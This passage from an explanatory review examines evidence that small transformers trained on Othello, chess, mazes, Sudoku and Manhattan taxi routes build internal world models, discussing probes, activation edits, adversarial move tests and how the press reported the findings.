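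A second reply argued more generally that a simple algorithm can look like a heap of unrelated rules when it runs in parallel. An ordinary program for finding legal moves might be a few nested loops, but someone watching a processor run it would see only a long series of local checks. If a parallel machine did all the checks at once, even their order would disappear. The commenter thought a better question, borrowed from the theory of circuits, was whether some short description generates the whole list of rules. If it does, the list may be the algorithm itself, laid out in parallel.

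By that standard, the evidence is mixed. One or two sentences are enough to generate all the patterns for legal moves, and the network has detectors for most of them. The A4 rule for flipping discs doesn't carry over elsewhere, which points the other way, but it is only one rule.

A 2025 post by Jim Maar offers a different account of this half of the problem. It proposes a circuit that copies disc colours forward from earlier moves, and reports mild evidence against the neuron rules. Singh and colleagues describe the mechanism as global circuits that carry changes of ownership from one move to the next, and explicitly say it is not rule-based. A transformer can do such copying as long as each layer copies from a less finished version of the board. This would be more general than a separate rule for each line of squares. But copying only preserves colours, so the network still has to work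 out which discs the latest move flipped, and it could use local rules for that.

### How often the network breaks the rules

If the network relies on fallible rules, it should make some of its errors on boards that the rules handle badly. Lin and colleagues suggested that this could explain the 0.01 per cent of cases in which its top choice is illegal, and proposed checking it.

Cao and colleagues used a more demanding test, in which the network generated 1,000 games by picking each move at random according to its own probabilities. In 115 of the games, it made at least one illegal move. Spread over the 58 moves that the network chose in each game, this is about 0.2 per cent per move, some 20 times the older figure. The two rates measure different things, though, because the older one counts only the network's top choice, while random picks occasionally land on a move to which the network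 gives a very low probability.

The same study also reports a figure of 7.1 per cent near the end of the game. The main text presents this as the probability that the next move is illegal, but the appendix describes it as the chance that at least one illegal move would have occurred by that point, averaged over games that are still legal. Reading it as a 7 per cent error rate on late moves would therefore be a mistake.

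Cao and colleagues also tested single captures. They took 1,000 positions in which a move flips exactly one disc, and compared that move with another legal move from the same position that leaves the disc alone. The probe's output for the disc differed between the two moves by about 14 logits on average, which multiplies the odds of one colour against the other by about a million. So whatever method the network uses for simple captures, the result is usually very clear.

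The study did not trace any illegal move to a rule that gave the wrong result. The bag of heuristics could explain the errors, but so could a mostly general procedure that needs more layers than the model has when the board is complicated.

### From a best guess to a verdict on AI

Mitchell brought Lin and colleagues' report to a much larger audience in February 2025 with *LLMs and World Models, Part 2*. She says a world model should be causal, abstract, relevant to the task and easy to use, and she accepts that Othello-GPT's internal board is causal and relevant. If Lin and colleagues are right, she writes, the network is more like Ptolemy's astronomy than a modern orrery. Ptolemy predicted the planets' positions quite well by adding circles to circles, but his system was cumbersome and did not reflect how the planets move. Mitchell notes that, as far as she knew, the report had not been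 peer reviewed.

She also suggests that people may differ from such networks because human memory, processing speed and energy are limited. People can't store huge numbers of specific rules, so they may have to form compact models. Lin and colleagues had a related worry about their own experiment, that Othello-GPT may have collected so many rules because it had room for them. It has 25 million parameters, and a network of that size can learn chess, a far larger game. Othello-GPT may therefore be a poor guide to language models, which have far more to learn relative to their size.

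Press coverage was sometimes less cautious than Mitchell. Mims's Wall Street Journal column, *We Now Know How AI 'Thinks'*, reports her view that it seems possible that models develop gigantic bags of heuristics, but its headline includes the claim that AI is "barely thinking at all". The column draws on studies of arithmetic and street directions as well as Othello.

Quanta Magazine's *‘World Models,’ an Old Idea in AI, Mount a Comeback* went further in September 2025, saying that today's AI systems appear to learn bags of heuristics "instead of world models". It compares researchers looking for a representation of the Othello board to people who hope to find an elephant but find only bits of snake, tree and rope. This is wrong about Othello-GPT, because linear probes recover the whole board with about 99 per cent accuracy. Lin and colleagues used such a probe throughout their work. They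 questioned how the network computes the board but did not deny that it has one.

### Are rules and a world model rivals?

Whether a network that relies on many local rules can have a world model depends on the definition. Li, Viégas and Wattenberg's definition allows it, because it places no limit on how a network computes the activations that contain the world model. The network could use a very large number of inelegant rules, as long as they produced the right board. They write that many networks may well combine a world model with heuristics, and give Othello-GPT as an example. They cite Nanda and colleagues and another early study of the network for this, so their argument does not depend on the 2024 report.

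Mitchell's stricter definition can exclude a world model made of many local rules, because a large set of rules for particular squares is neither abstract nor compact. Her test case is a ten-by-ten board, which the rules could not handle. But Othello-GPT has no tokens for the extra squares, so nobody could enter such a game without changing the network and training it further. A network with a fully general method for flipping discs would need the same changes.

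Tests on the ordinary board are fairer, and the network has done well on several, including the withheld opening and the unreachable boards. *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (Keyon Vafa and colleagues, 2024) tested whether a network treats two lists of moves the same when they lead to the same board, and differently when they lead to different boards. The network trained on random games did well on both, but the one trained on championship games did not. The network in which Lin and colleagues found their rules was also trained on random games. So a network can use many local rules and still keep track of the board consistently, at least in the situations tested so far.

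*The Heuristics Hypothesis*, a 2024 LessWrong post, goes beyond compatibility and argues that networks implement their world models *as* heuristics. It acknowledges that any computation, even a flawless algorithm, can be broken into heuristics if you use enough of them, so finding some proves little. It also warns that researchers find simple rules more easily than complex structures, so the published evidence probably makes networks look more rule-bound than they are.

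Lin and colleagues gave the A4 neuron as an example of a heuristic, while Cao and colleagues describe it as part of a circuit for the rule that trapped discs change colour. Both descriptions are fair, because the neuron helps to apply that rule but sometimes misfires.

*World Modeling in Transformers* (2026) proposes studying separately how a network represents its environment, keeps track of its situation and uses that information, instead of looking for a single, self-contained world model. In Othello-GPT, researchers have good evidence of how the network represents the board and a fair account of how it uses that representation to find legal moves. They know least about how it keeps the pieces' colours up to date, which the "bag of heuristics" idea was meant to explain.

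## The same search in chess, mazes and Sudoku

Most of the evidence about Othello-GPT comes from the version trained on random games. The version trained on championship games represented the board less accurately. Adam Karvonen, an independent researcher, called this a major caveat in a blog post, *A Chess-GPT Linear Emergent World Representation*, because random sampling isn't an option for most kinds of data, such as useful computer programs. Chess is a good test of whether the Othello result extends to data that people produced, because websites have recorded billions of human games.

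### Asking a chess model where its pieces are

Toshniwal, Wiseman and colleagues (2021), in *Chess as a Testbed for Language Model State Tracking*, tested a chess model without probes. They wrote each move as two tokens, the start square and the end square, so f1b5 means the piece on f1 goes to b5. They then gave the model the moves of a game followed by only the start square of the next move. The most probable next token is the model's prediction of where that piece goes. If there is a bishop on f1 and the model predicts g1, it has either failed to track the bishop's position or not learned how bishops move.

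To separate these two possibilities, they also trained models on games in which a letter for the piece type sometimes came before a move. They could then give one of these models a game followed by "N", for knight, and check whether it named a square with a knight that could move.

| Training games | Legal end square, piece that moved next | Legal end square, another movable piece | Correct start square for the type of piece that moved next |
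|---|---|---|---|
| 15,000 | 74.0% | 65.5% | 91.3% |
| 50,000 | 92.9% | 85.8% | 98.2% |
| 200,000 | 97.7% | 91.9% | 100.0% |

The 1,000 test positions came 51 to 100 moves into a game. None of the move sequences leading to them appeared in the training data, so reciting a memorized game can't explain the results.

The models did worse when tested on a piece that the player had not chosen to move. Such a piece often has legal moves but no sensible ones, and human games contain few pointless moves. A model trained on human games therefore gets little evidence about whether a move missing from its training data is illegal or merely bad.

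### Probing a network trained on human games

Karvonen (2024), in *Emergent World Models and Latent Variable Estimation in Chess-Playing Language Models*, suspected that the championship version of Othello-GPT had been trained on too few games. He trained networks with 8 and 16 layers on 16 million human games from the website Lichess, about 120 times as many as that version had. The networks predicted one character at a time in ordinary chess notation, where Nf3 means a knight moves to f3. This notation usually leaves out where the knight came from, so anyone following the game has to work out which square is now empty.

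The larger network made legal moves 99.8 per cent of the time and scored 64 per cent against the weakest setting of Stockfish, a chess program. In a random sample of 100 of its games, every one differed from all the training games by the tenth turn. Karvonen trained the probes on 10,000 games and tested them on another 10,000, none of which the network had seen.

These checks rule out whole games that appeared in training, but individual positions could still be repeats. Positions from the first few moves of most games must occur many times among 16 million games. Repeats are probably rare later in a game, as they were for the chess model MAV.

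Linear probes classified each square as empty or as holding one of 12 kinds of piece. They were right for 99.6 per cent of squares in the 16-layer network and 99.1 per cent in the 8-layer one, compared with about 75 per cent in untrained networks. As in the Othello work, Karvonen labelled pieces by whether they belonged to the player about to move.

The blog post reported 99.2 per cent accuracy per square, and a reader pointed out that this could mean only half of the boards were completely right. An error rate of 0.8 per cent over 64 squares is about 0.51 wrong squares per board, so if no board had more than one, about half of the boards would have an error. By the same calculation, 99.6 per cent accuracy means at least 74 per cent of boards were completely right.

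### Removing a piece

To test whether the network uses this board, Karvonen found a piece that it was about to move and subtracted the probe's direction for that piece from the activations. The list of moves in the input stayed the same. He then sampled five moves from the network in each of 5,000 positions. These are the results for the 16-layer network:

| | Legal on the real board | Legal with the piece removed |
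|---|---|---|
| No edit | 99.9% | 40.5% |
| Edit | 85.4% | 92.0% |

The rise from 40.5 to 92.0 per cent is less impressive than it looks, because a network that only became less likely to move the chosen piece would pass much of this test. Most other legal moves are legal whether or not that piece is on the board.

The drop in legal moves on the real board is better evidence. After the edit, 14.6 per cent of moves were illegal on the real board but only 8.0 per cent on the edited one. So at least 6.6 per cent of all moves were legal only if the piece was gone, for instance because another piece moved to its square. The network was therefore treating the square as empty at least some of the time. But the edit had side effects, and in Karvonen's example it made the other pawns harder to read from the activations.

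*Mixture of Masters* (2026) cites these results as a sign that strong chess models do more than memorize statistics about moves. Mei builds on the same results in *Understanding How Chess-Playing Language Models Compute Linear Board Representations*, which proposes an algorithm by which such a network computes the board.

### How good are the players?

Weak players also make different moves from strong ones, so a network can predict human games better if it estimates how good the players are. Karvonen trained a probe to tell whether a player's Elo rating, the standard measure of chess strength, was below 1550 or above 2050. The probe was right 90.5 per cent of the time on the 16-layer network and 69.3 per cent on an untrained one.

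He then averaged the network's activations over 2,000 games between strong players and subtracted the average for 2,000 games between weak ones. Adding the resulting vector to the activations barely helped in ordinary games, raising the network's score against Stockfish from 69.6 to 72.3 per cent. Subtracting the vector cut the score to 11.9 per cent.

Adding the vector had a much larger effect in games that began with 20 random moves. The network scored 16.7 per cent in these games without the edit and 43.2 per cent with it. Karvonen thinks the network treats the random moves as a sign of weak players and continues in the same style. The skill probe supports this, as it classified 99.4 per cent of such games as low-skill. A reader asked whether random openings push the result of any game closer to even. Karvonen checked by playing two levels of Stockfish against each other, and the stronger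 one scored 81.2 per cent both with and without the random moves.

The version of Othello-GPT trained on random games had no player skill to learn. Differences in skill also make legal moves harder to use as a test of a world model, because a network trained on human games may have learned more about chess than it uses when it imitates a weak player.

### Setting out to make a model break the rules

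A model that makes legal moves in 99.8 per cent of ordinary positions could still often make illegal moves in positions that people rarely reach. Balogh and Jelasity (2026) searched for such failures in *Verification of the Implicit World Model in a Generative Model via Adversarial Sequences*. They call a model sound if it chooses a legal move after every legal sequence of moves, so a single counterexample proves it unsound.

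They trained 24 chess models, using six sets of games and four training methods, and played White against each of them. White makes only legal moves, but picks them to cause trouble. If s is the game so far and M(b | s, a) is the probability that the model gives to reply b after White plays a, then White's strongest strategy is to choose

a* = the legal move a that maximizes [ the largest M(b | s, a) over all illegal replies b ]

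White looks one move ahead and chooses the move that brings the model closest to an illegal reply. The attack needs the rules of chess and the model's probabilities, but not its activations.

None of the models was sound. The attack worked in 97 per cent of games against a model trained on ten million random games, though this model made legal moves 99.9 per cent of the time in ordinary tests. A model trained on the 16 million Lichess games did better at first, failing in about 39 per cent of games. But those games had all started with ten moves from its training data. When they started with random legal moves instead, the failure rate rose:

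| Opening for the Lichess model | Strongest attack succeeds | White plays at random |
|---|---|---|
| 10 moves from the training data | about 39% | 11% |
| 20 random moves | 67% | 24% |
| 40 random moves | 79% | 36% |
| 60 random moves | 86% | 50% |

Balogh and Jelasity conclude that the Lichess model had looked reliable because it keeps returning to familiar kinds of games.

The success rates include cases in which the model wrongly predicted that the game was over. Against the model trained on ten million random games, 50 per cent of games produced such a false ending and 45 per cent produced an illegal move. A false ending breaks the rules, but it isn't always a mistake about the board. About 70 per cent of the Lichess games end early, usually because a player resigns, so a model trained on them could predict an early ending just by imitating people. When White played the legal moves to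 which the Lichess model gave the highest probability, the model made an illegal move in 3 per cent of games and predicted a false ending in 21 per cent.

Walker and Lyons (2026), in *Chess-World-Model*, found a similar gap between human and random games with a different method. They trained networks to output the complete position after every move, including details such as castling rights. Their second-largest networks got every detail right in at least 99.85 per cent of positions from human games, but in only 92.5 to 98.1 per cent of positions from random games of the same length, depending on the design. The largest networks narrowed the gap but did not close it. Because these networks were trained on the positions themselves, the results can't show whether a network trained only to predict moves would learn to represent the board. They do show that tests on human games can miss errors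 that random games reveal.

### What the failures say about the probed board

Balogh and Jelasity also tried choosing White's moves to maximize the error of a linear probe for the board. If the model chose its moves using the board that the probe decodes, this should have been a good way to cause illegal moves. It caused them in only about 6 per cent of games against the Lichess model, less often than random play did. In about four fifths of those cases, the move was also illegal on the board that the probe decoded.

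Balogh and Jelasity then trained models to predict moves and report the board at the same time. For the Lichess games, this raised the share of squares the probe read correctly from 97 to 100 per cent, but the strongest attack still worked in about 35 per cent of games. A probe can therefore read the board perfectly from a model that then makes an illegal move. They conclude that in most of their models the probed board plays no causal role in predicting the next token.

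Balogh and Jelasity read the board only from the last layer, where little computation remains to turn it into a move, so their result does not necessarily contradict Karvonen's. His most accurate probes were at the sixth layer of his 8-layer network and the twelfth of his 16-layer one. In the smaller network, he also removed a piece from the internal board by editing one layer at a time. When he edited the fifth layer, 85.5 per cent of the resulting moves were legal on the edited board, compared with 42.5 per cent for the last layer and 41.0 per cent with no edit. Given these results, one would expect a board read from the last layer to have almost no influence on the next move.

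The attacks show that a board representation doesn't guarantee legal play. The most common errors included moving a piece that was blocked or pinned, which can happen even if the model correctly represents where every piece is.

Neither study used a large pretrained model. Harang, Naradowsky and colleagues (2025), in *Tracking World States with Language Models*, asked GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, to write out the board after 5 to 50 moves of real games. They checked whether random four-move continuations from GPT-4o's board were also legal on the real one. The share that were legal fell from about 60 per cent for the shortest games to 1.5 per cent for the longest. This is weak evidence about GPT-4o's activations, because writing out a board is a separate task from choosing a move, and a model could fail at it for reasons such as formatting.

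### Switching maze connections on and off

In *Transformers Use Causal World Models in Maze-Solving Tasks* (2024), Spies, Edwards and colleagues trained transformers to find paths through small mazes. The input lists every pair of connected cells in random order, with a semicolon after each pair, followed by the start and the target. The model then writes out the path. The researchers studied two models, Stan, which solved 96.6 per cent of mazes, and Terry, which solved 94.3 per cent.

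In both models, attention heads in the first layer gather the two cells of each connection at the semicolon that follows it. Spies and colleagues then used a sparse autoencoder, the method that found the Golden Gate Bridge feature in Claude, to split the activations into features. Terry had a single feature for each connection, while Stan combined a feature for each connection with a general one that appeared at semicolons. The researchers think the general feature explains why earlier attempts to edit mazes with linear probes failed, since changing the activations along a probe's direction in a model like Stan would disturb that feature too.

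Spies and colleagues added or removed connections in the mazes by setting a connection's feature at every semicolon to a high value or to zero. An edit counted as successful if the model's path fitted the altered maze. Adding connections worked better than removing them. Spies and colleagues suggest that the models rely more on signs that a connection is present than on signs that it is absent. Another possibility is that later layers recover a removed connection from the input, where it is still listed, much as Othello-GPT restored the old colour of an edited disc.

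Stan failed completely on inputs with more connections than it had seen in training, because it learns a separate code for each position in the input. But switching on an extra connection in its activations worked 35 per cent of the time, so its method for finding paths could sometimes handle a maze that it couldn't process as input.

This may bear on another of Balogh and Jelasity's findings. Some of their models, which they had trained to give equal probability to every legal option, collapsed once games passed 150 moves, the longest in the training data. They took this as a sign that the models had no abstract representation of the board. But a model can also fail on long inputs because of how it encodes position, as Stan did. Position encoding can't be the whole explanation, though, because Balogh and Jelasity's LLaMA models, which encode position as Terry does, failed about as often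 when trained this way on ten million random games.

### A Sudoku board without cells

A Sudoku player fills a nine-by-nine grid so that each row, column and three-by-three box contains every digit from 1 to 9 once. In *Transformers Linearly Represent Highly Structured World Models*, a 2026 paper from the machine-learning conference ICML, Kniazev and Fijalkow trained an eight-layer transformer on step-by-step solutions from a solving program. Each token represents a placement, such as a 9 in row 3, column 5. The network completely solved 97.5 per cent of 150,000 new puzzles.

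They first looked for the board as a person would describe it, by training probes to read the digit in each cell after the network had processed the clues. Accuracy never rose above about 80 per cent. They then used linear probes to test whether each row, column and box contained each digit, which makes 27 × 9 = 243 yes-or-no questions. From the middle layers on, these probes were essentially perfect.

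A solver needs these facts because a digit can go in an empty cell only if it is missing from the cell's row, column and box. A linear probe can therefore find the possible digits by adding up three facts. But the same facts don't determine which digit a filled cell holds, since a 3 could be in the cell's row, column and box without being in the cell itself.

The directions of the probes fit this account closely. Suppose that "3 is missing" has a separate direction for each row, column and box, all of length 1 and at right angles. The direction for "3 can go in this cell" would then be

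w = (row + column + box) / √3

The cosine similarity between two cells' directions would be k/3, where k is the number of groups they share. This predicts 0 for cells with no group in common, 0.33 for one and 0.67 for two. The measured averages were close to 0, about 0.33 and about 0.65.

A researcher who tried only the first probes might have concluded that the network had a mediocre model of the board. The black and white labels led to the same mistake in Othello. Both times, the probes scored low because the researchers had chosen the wrong description of the board.

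The evidence that the network uses these directions is less clear. Kniazev and Fijalkow edited the activations to represent a digit as already present in a cell's row, column and box. At the fourth and fifth layers, this changed the network's top choice in over 99 per cent of cases. But the same kind of edit at the first layer, before the representation has formed, changed it in 98.7 per cent, so a changed choice is weak evidence by itself. The fall in the original choice's score is more informative because it was largest in the middle layers.

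Their tests of single components are more convincing. Switching off an attention head that specializes in one region of the grid made illegal placements more likely in that region but not in a comparable one. They also found 91 neurons in the last layer that each respond when one particular cell has only one possible digit left. Switching off a cell's neurons cut the probability of the correct placement there by 0.59 on average, but barely affected another cell on the same board that also had only one possible digit left.

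### How the controls compare

| Study | Guard against memorized examples | Comparison for what the researchers read | Test of whether the model uses it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Toshniwal and colleagues | Move sequences absent from training | No probe | None on activations |
| Karvonen | Games absent from training | Untrained network | Removing a piece |
| Balogh and Jelasity | Random openings absent from training | True board | Attacking the probe |
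| Spies and colleagues | New mazes | Features checked against attention heads | Adding and removing connections |
| Kniazev and Fijalkow | New puzzles | Probes for three descriptions of the board | Edits; switching off heads and neurons |

None of the studies measured an input-only floor, and this matters most for the mazes and Sudoku. The input lists all of a maze's connections. In Sudoku, a linear probe that saw only a list of which clues were present could tell whether a row contained a 3 by checking nine entries. The floor would be 100 per cent, so a probe of the network could not score higher. These networks have organized the information they were given into a form they can use, but the models found in them are not "learned" by Li, Viégas and Wattenberg's definition, because they are just as easy to read from the input.

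Chess is a better test because the input doesn't state the position, but an untrained network is a weak baseline. In Othello, Garg's simple summary of the moves predicted more squares correctly than probes on an untrained network did, and the same may be true in chess. Comparing Karvonen's probes with such a summary would show more clearly how much of the tracking the network does.

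## Taxi routes through Manhattan

The evidence on transformers trained on taxi routes conflicts much as it did in chess, where a probe could read the board from networks that still made illegal moves. Sceptics often cite the taxi networks as evidence against world models. In *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, Keyon Vafa, Justin Chen and their colleagues judged three of these networks by the routes they produced, and concluded that none had recovered the street map of Manhattan. In September 2026, Pierre Beckmann, Matthieu Queloz and André Freitas examined the activations of the best of the three. They report in *World Modeling in Transformers* that it contains a highly faithful map.

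The real map has 4,580 intersections and 9,846 streets, each running from one intersection to the next in one of eight compass directions. A ride is a list that gives the origin, the destination, each direction the taxi takes (N, NW, E and so on) and a marker for the end. Vafa and colleagues studied one network for each of three sets of rides:

- *Shortest paths*: 2.9 million rides that take the shortest route between pick-up and drop-off points from 2014 taxi records.
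- *Noisy shortest paths*: 31 million rides that take the shortest route after simulated traffic has lengthened some streets.
- *Random walks*: 91 million rides that pick a legal street at random at every intersection.

All three networks did well on the usual tests. Between 96 and 99 per cent of the routes they generated for new origin-destination pairs were valid, and the shortest-paths network found the true shortest path 97 per cent of the time. The direction they rated most probable was almost always legal. Linear probes correctly identified the taxi's current intersection in 91 to 99 per cent of cases.

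Because the pairs were new, the networks could not just reproduce a stored route. But they had seen the individual streets many times, on average more than 400,000 times each in the random walks. Any map has to store each street separately, because where one street leads can't be deduced from the others. The important question is whether the network combines the streets consistently.

### Two tests from automata theory

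Vafa and colleagues treat the city as a deterministic finite automaton, a system with a finite number of states and a fixed rule for which state each symbol leads to. Here a state consists of the taxi's current intersection and its destination, and the symbols are directions. A model recovers the automaton if, for every state q and every route s that leads to q,

L_m(s) = L_W(q)

L_W(q) is the set of continuations that are legal from q, and L_m(s) is the set that the model accepts after s.

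A model that accepts exactly the legal next turns in every state meets this condition. But a model can be nearly perfect at choosing legal turns and still be far from meeting it. Vafa and colleagues illustrate this with a version of Connect 4 in which players drop discs into seven columns until the grid is full. If each column holds 1,000 discs, a model that has no information about the board and always gives every column a probability of one seventh makes legal moves in more than 99 per cent of positions.

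Looking more than one move ahead solves this problem. By the Myhill–Nerode theorem, for any two different states of a minimal automaton, at least one continuation, possibly a long one, is allowed from one state but not the other. As an example, a town could be three blocks wide and three blocks tall, with one-way streets that all run north or east and taxis that start at the south-west corner.

| Two routes | Where they lead | What a correct model accepts |
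|---|---|---|
| N, E and E, N | The same corner | The same continuations after both |
| N, N and N, E | Different corners | "N, N" after the second route only |

A test of the next turn cannot distinguish the second pair, because N and E are legal from both corners. The difference appears only two turns later, when the first taxi would leave the town.

The *compression* test uses pairs of routes to the same state. A model fails on a pair if it accepts some continuation after one route but not after the other. The *distinction* test uses routes to different states and measures how well the model identifies the continuations that separate those states. Recall is the share of these continuations that the model identifies, and precision is the share of the continuations it identifies that really separate the states. A network gives every direction some probability, so Vafa and colleagues counted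 a direction as accepted if its probability was above 1 per cent.

| Training rides | Compression | Distinction precision | Distinction recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest paths | 10% | 35% | 20% |
| Noisy shortest paths | 5% | 37% | 24% |
| Random walks | 50% | 99% | 100% |

The network trained on random walks told different states apart almost perfectly, but treated two routes to the same state alike only half the time. The other two networks did badly on both tests.

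The compression test is very strict. For each pair of routes, the experimenters sampled 30 continuations after the first route and checked every turn of each one after the second. A single turn below the threshold fails the pair. Continuations are about 80 turns long, so each pair requires about 2,400 checks. If each check had an independent 0.03 per cent chance of failing, only about half the pairs would pass.

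The score also depends on the threshold. When Vafa and colleagues lowered it from 1 per cent to 0.01 per cent, the random-walk network's compression rose from 46 to 79 per cent in a smaller sample, while its distinction scores stayed at 97 per cent or above. At a threshold of 0.0001 per cent, compression reached 99 per cent but distinction recall fell to 11 per cent. They correctly conclude that no threshold makes any of the networks coherent, but the 50 per cent does not mean that half the map is missing.

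### Rebuilding a map from the rides

Vafa and colleagues then drew the map implied by the networks' rides. Their algorithm starts with the real intersections and no streets, and follows each of 6,400 generated rides from its origin. If a turn exists in Manhattan, the algorithm draws the real street. Otherwise, it adds a street of up to half a mile to the intersection that allows the largest number of the ride's following turns. The random-walk network's map included streets labelled north-west that ran east, and flyovers above other streets.

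Vafa and colleagues tested whether a few errors could have spoiled an otherwise good map. They took correct rides and changed one direction at random in 20 per cent of them, to match the share of the network's own rides that were invalid. The map rebuilt from these rides was much closer to the real one than the map rebuilt from the network's rides.

This control rules out isolated typing errors, but not errors about where the taxi is. After a random typing error, the rest of the ride still fits the original route, so the false street usually leads to the same place as the real one. But if a network with a perfect map lost track of the taxi's position and continued as if it were a few blocks away, its next turns would be legal from there. The algorithm would then join the two places with a new street, which could easily be a flyover.

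The rides were also harder than those in training, because their origins and destinations were random pairs. According to Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas, these were typically 32 moves apart, compared with 9 in training. Vafa and colleagues repeated the exercise with pairs like those in training. More than 95 per cent of the rides were then valid, but the maps still contained many false streets. However, this version used 50,000 rides, and the algorithm never removes a street it has drawn, so even a low error rate would leave many false streets on the map.

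### Forcing the taxi off its route

Vafa and colleagues tested whether the networks could recover from a wrong turn, as a driver with a good map can. They sometimes replaced the network's chosen turn with another legal one from which the destination could still be reached. Random detours used a legal turn chosen at random, and adversarial detours used the legal turn to which the network gave the lowest probability. The table shows the percentage of rides that were valid, by how often the researchers intervened.

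| Training rides | Detours | 0% of turns | 1% | 10% | 50% | 75% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest paths | Random | 99 | 69 | 8 | 0 | 0 |
| Shortest paths | Adversarial | 99 | 66 | 6 | 0 | 0 |
| Noisy shortest paths | Random | 96 | 52 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| Noisy shortest paths | Adversarial | 96 | 64 | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| Random walks | Random | 99 | 99 | 100 | 97 | 74 |
| Random walks | Adversarial | 99 | 100 | 100 | 93 | 51 |

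The shortest-paths network was even more fragile than the 69 per cent suggests, because a single detour seems to have ruined nearly every ride that had one. Its training rides averaged about 38 turns, so with a 1 per cent chance of a detour at each turn, roughly 68 per cent of rides would have no detour. This network was trained only on shortest routes, and a ride with a detour is usually no longer a shortest route. The random-walk network was trained on rides that wandered all over the city, and its rides rarely failed until most of the turns were forced.

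Reports of the study often left out this difference. In MIT's *Despite its impressive output, generative AI doesn’t have a coherent understanding* (2024), Vafa describes closing 1 per cent of the streets and seeing accuracy fall from nearly 100 per cent to 67. Those figures match the shortest-paths network, but the experiment replaced turns and did not close any streets. Quanta Magazine repeated the description to support its claim about bags of heuristics. Live Science's headline, *Large language models not fit for real world use, scientists warn*, stretched the finding to large language models.

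### Othello and seating puzzles

The two original versions of Othello-GPT show the same contrast between kinds of training data. In the tests by Vafa and colleagues, the version trained on random games scored 98 per cent on compression, 99 per cent on distinction precision and 100 per cent on distinction recall. The version trained on championship games scored 0, 65 and 27 per cent on the same measures. When the researchers replaced 10 per cent of the championship version's moves with random legal ones, only 5 per cent of its games stayed legal. The random-games version kept at least 96 per cent of its games legal even when they replaced half of its moves.

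So the study also contains some of the best behavioural evidence for a world model in a small network. People who cite it against world models rarely mention that evidence, perhaps because the taxi maps are so striking. NeurIPS, a major machine-learning conference, selected *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* as a spotlight paper in 2024.

The study also tested eight pretrained language models on logic puzzles. Three people sit in three seats, and the model receives statements such as "Person A is sitting in seat 1". The state is the set of seatings consistent with the statements so far. GPT-4 solved every puzzle in which the statements fixed the whole arrangement, but it passed the compression test for only 21 per cent of states. A version of Qwen 1.5 had the best compression score, 53 per cent.

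These scores are harder to interpret than the taxi results. The researchers could not inspect the probabilities for every continuation, so they asked each model whether a further statement was possible. A model passed only if its answers for two equivalent lists of statements matched on all five continuations tested. A model that answered nine questions in ten correctly, with independent errors, would pass only about 37 per cent of the time. Low scores could therefore come from ordinary reasoning mistakes or from the lack of a coherent model. All eight models tested are also now well behind the best available.

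### Longer training and a different objective

The random-walk network was trained for only one pass through its data. Teoh, Tomar and colleagues (2025) found in *Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models* that one pass was not enough for performance to level off. They trained a narrower network on the same rides for six passes. With random detours at 75 per cent of turns, 85 per cent of its rides were valid, compared with 74 per cent in the original study.

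They also trained a network to predict both the next direction and its own next internal state. A transformer can look up any earlier token, so ordinary training does little to make it gather all the relevant information into its current activations. The extra objective encourages this. It raised the share of valid rides under detours to 95 per cent, and the rebuilt map had fewer false streets, most of them short. The 2026 paper *Toward Consistent World Models with Multi-Token Prediction and Latent Semantic Enhancement* also reports better compression on the shortest-paths rides when a network predicts several tokens at once.

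The gains in compression are less certain. Teoh and colleagues reported scores of 0.65 with ordinary training and 0.71 with the new objective. Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas ran the original test code on the same two networks and got 0.52 and 0.56. They also got 0.52 for the older network, so longer training may not have made the network more consistent by Vafa and colleagues' measure, although it clearly made it better at handling detours.

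### Looking for intersections and streets inside the network

Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas studied the original random-walk network in the most detail. For each intersection, they averaged the network's activations over training rides that passed through it and subtracted the overall average, which gave them one direction in the activations per intersection. On new rides, they took the taxi's position to be the intersection whose average was closest. At the eighteenth of the network's 48 layers, this was correct at least 90 per cent of the time for 99.6 per cent of intersections.

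They then tested whether the network uses these directions by "teleporting" the taxi. Suppose intersections X and T are each one turn from the destination, but the taxi has to go north from X and east from T. With the taxi at X, the researchers left the input alone and changed the activations at one layer:

x′ = x + 1.5u_T − 1.5u_X

Here u_X and u_T are the directions for the two intersections. If the network uses these directions, it should choose east after the edit. In 200 such cases, it chose the correct turn from T 93 per cent of the time, compared with 8 per cent when the edit used random intersections and 0 per cent without the edit. Across all the cases the researchers could construct, the edit worked more than half the time for 94 per cent of intersections.

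A map has to show where the streets lead as well as where the intersections are, and the researchers tested for this in two ways. First, they activated the direction for one intersection, gave the network a legal turn, and checked which intersection's direction grew most. Out of 4,516 candidates, the correct next intersection ranked first for 76.6 per cent of streets and in the top five for 93.3 per cent. Second, they trained linear probes to predict the next intersection from the activations during ordinary rides. At intersections left out of their training, the probes were right 89.2 per cent of the time. As far as these methods can show, the map is good but less complete than the figure for intersections suggests.

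Neither study measured how accurately the taxi's position could be predicted from the input alone. Someone who knew the origin and counted the turns in each direction could place the taxi roughly, although naming the exact intersection would be much harder. Another experiment gives better evidence that the network tracks the position. On rides of 27 to 34 moves, the researchers erased the position information from the activations at all earlier moves. Their success at reading the current intersection fell from 99.8 to 14.8 per cent. When they kept only the six most recent positions, it was 91.7 per cent. The network seems to update a running estimate of where the taxi is, instead of working it out again from the full list of turns.

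The network also represents the direction of the destination, which the researchers call a goal compass. When they removed it, more than 99 per cent of turns were still legal, but the share of rides that reached a destination 18 to 32 moves away fell from 94 to 23 per cent. A network could therefore represent the streets accurately and still often fail to reach distant destinations.

### How a network with a good map makes illegal turns

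If the map is this good, the illegal turns need another explanation. Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas found that the network made an illegal turn on 8.5 per cent of the rides that Vafa and colleagues used for their reconstruction. In all, 20 per cent of the rides were invalid, but many of these failed without leaving the streets, for instance by never reaching the destination.

The network has to distinguish more than 4,500 intersections with only 1,600 activations per layer, so their directions cannot all be at right angles. In fact, 90 per cent of their variation fits into 244 dimensions. When the network activates one intersection, it partly activates others whose directions overlap with it. Let s be the strength of the signal for the true intersection and θ the angle between its direction and that of a wrong one. The true intersection scores s plus some noise, and the wrong one scores s cos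 θ plus some noise. The wrong one comes out ahead if the noise favours it by more than

s(1 − cos θ)

A weaker signal therefore makes errors more likely. In one group of illegal turns, the median signal was 244 and the median cos θ was 0.38, which gives a margin of about 151. Raising the signal to 509, as the researchers did in one repair, would increase the margin to about 316.

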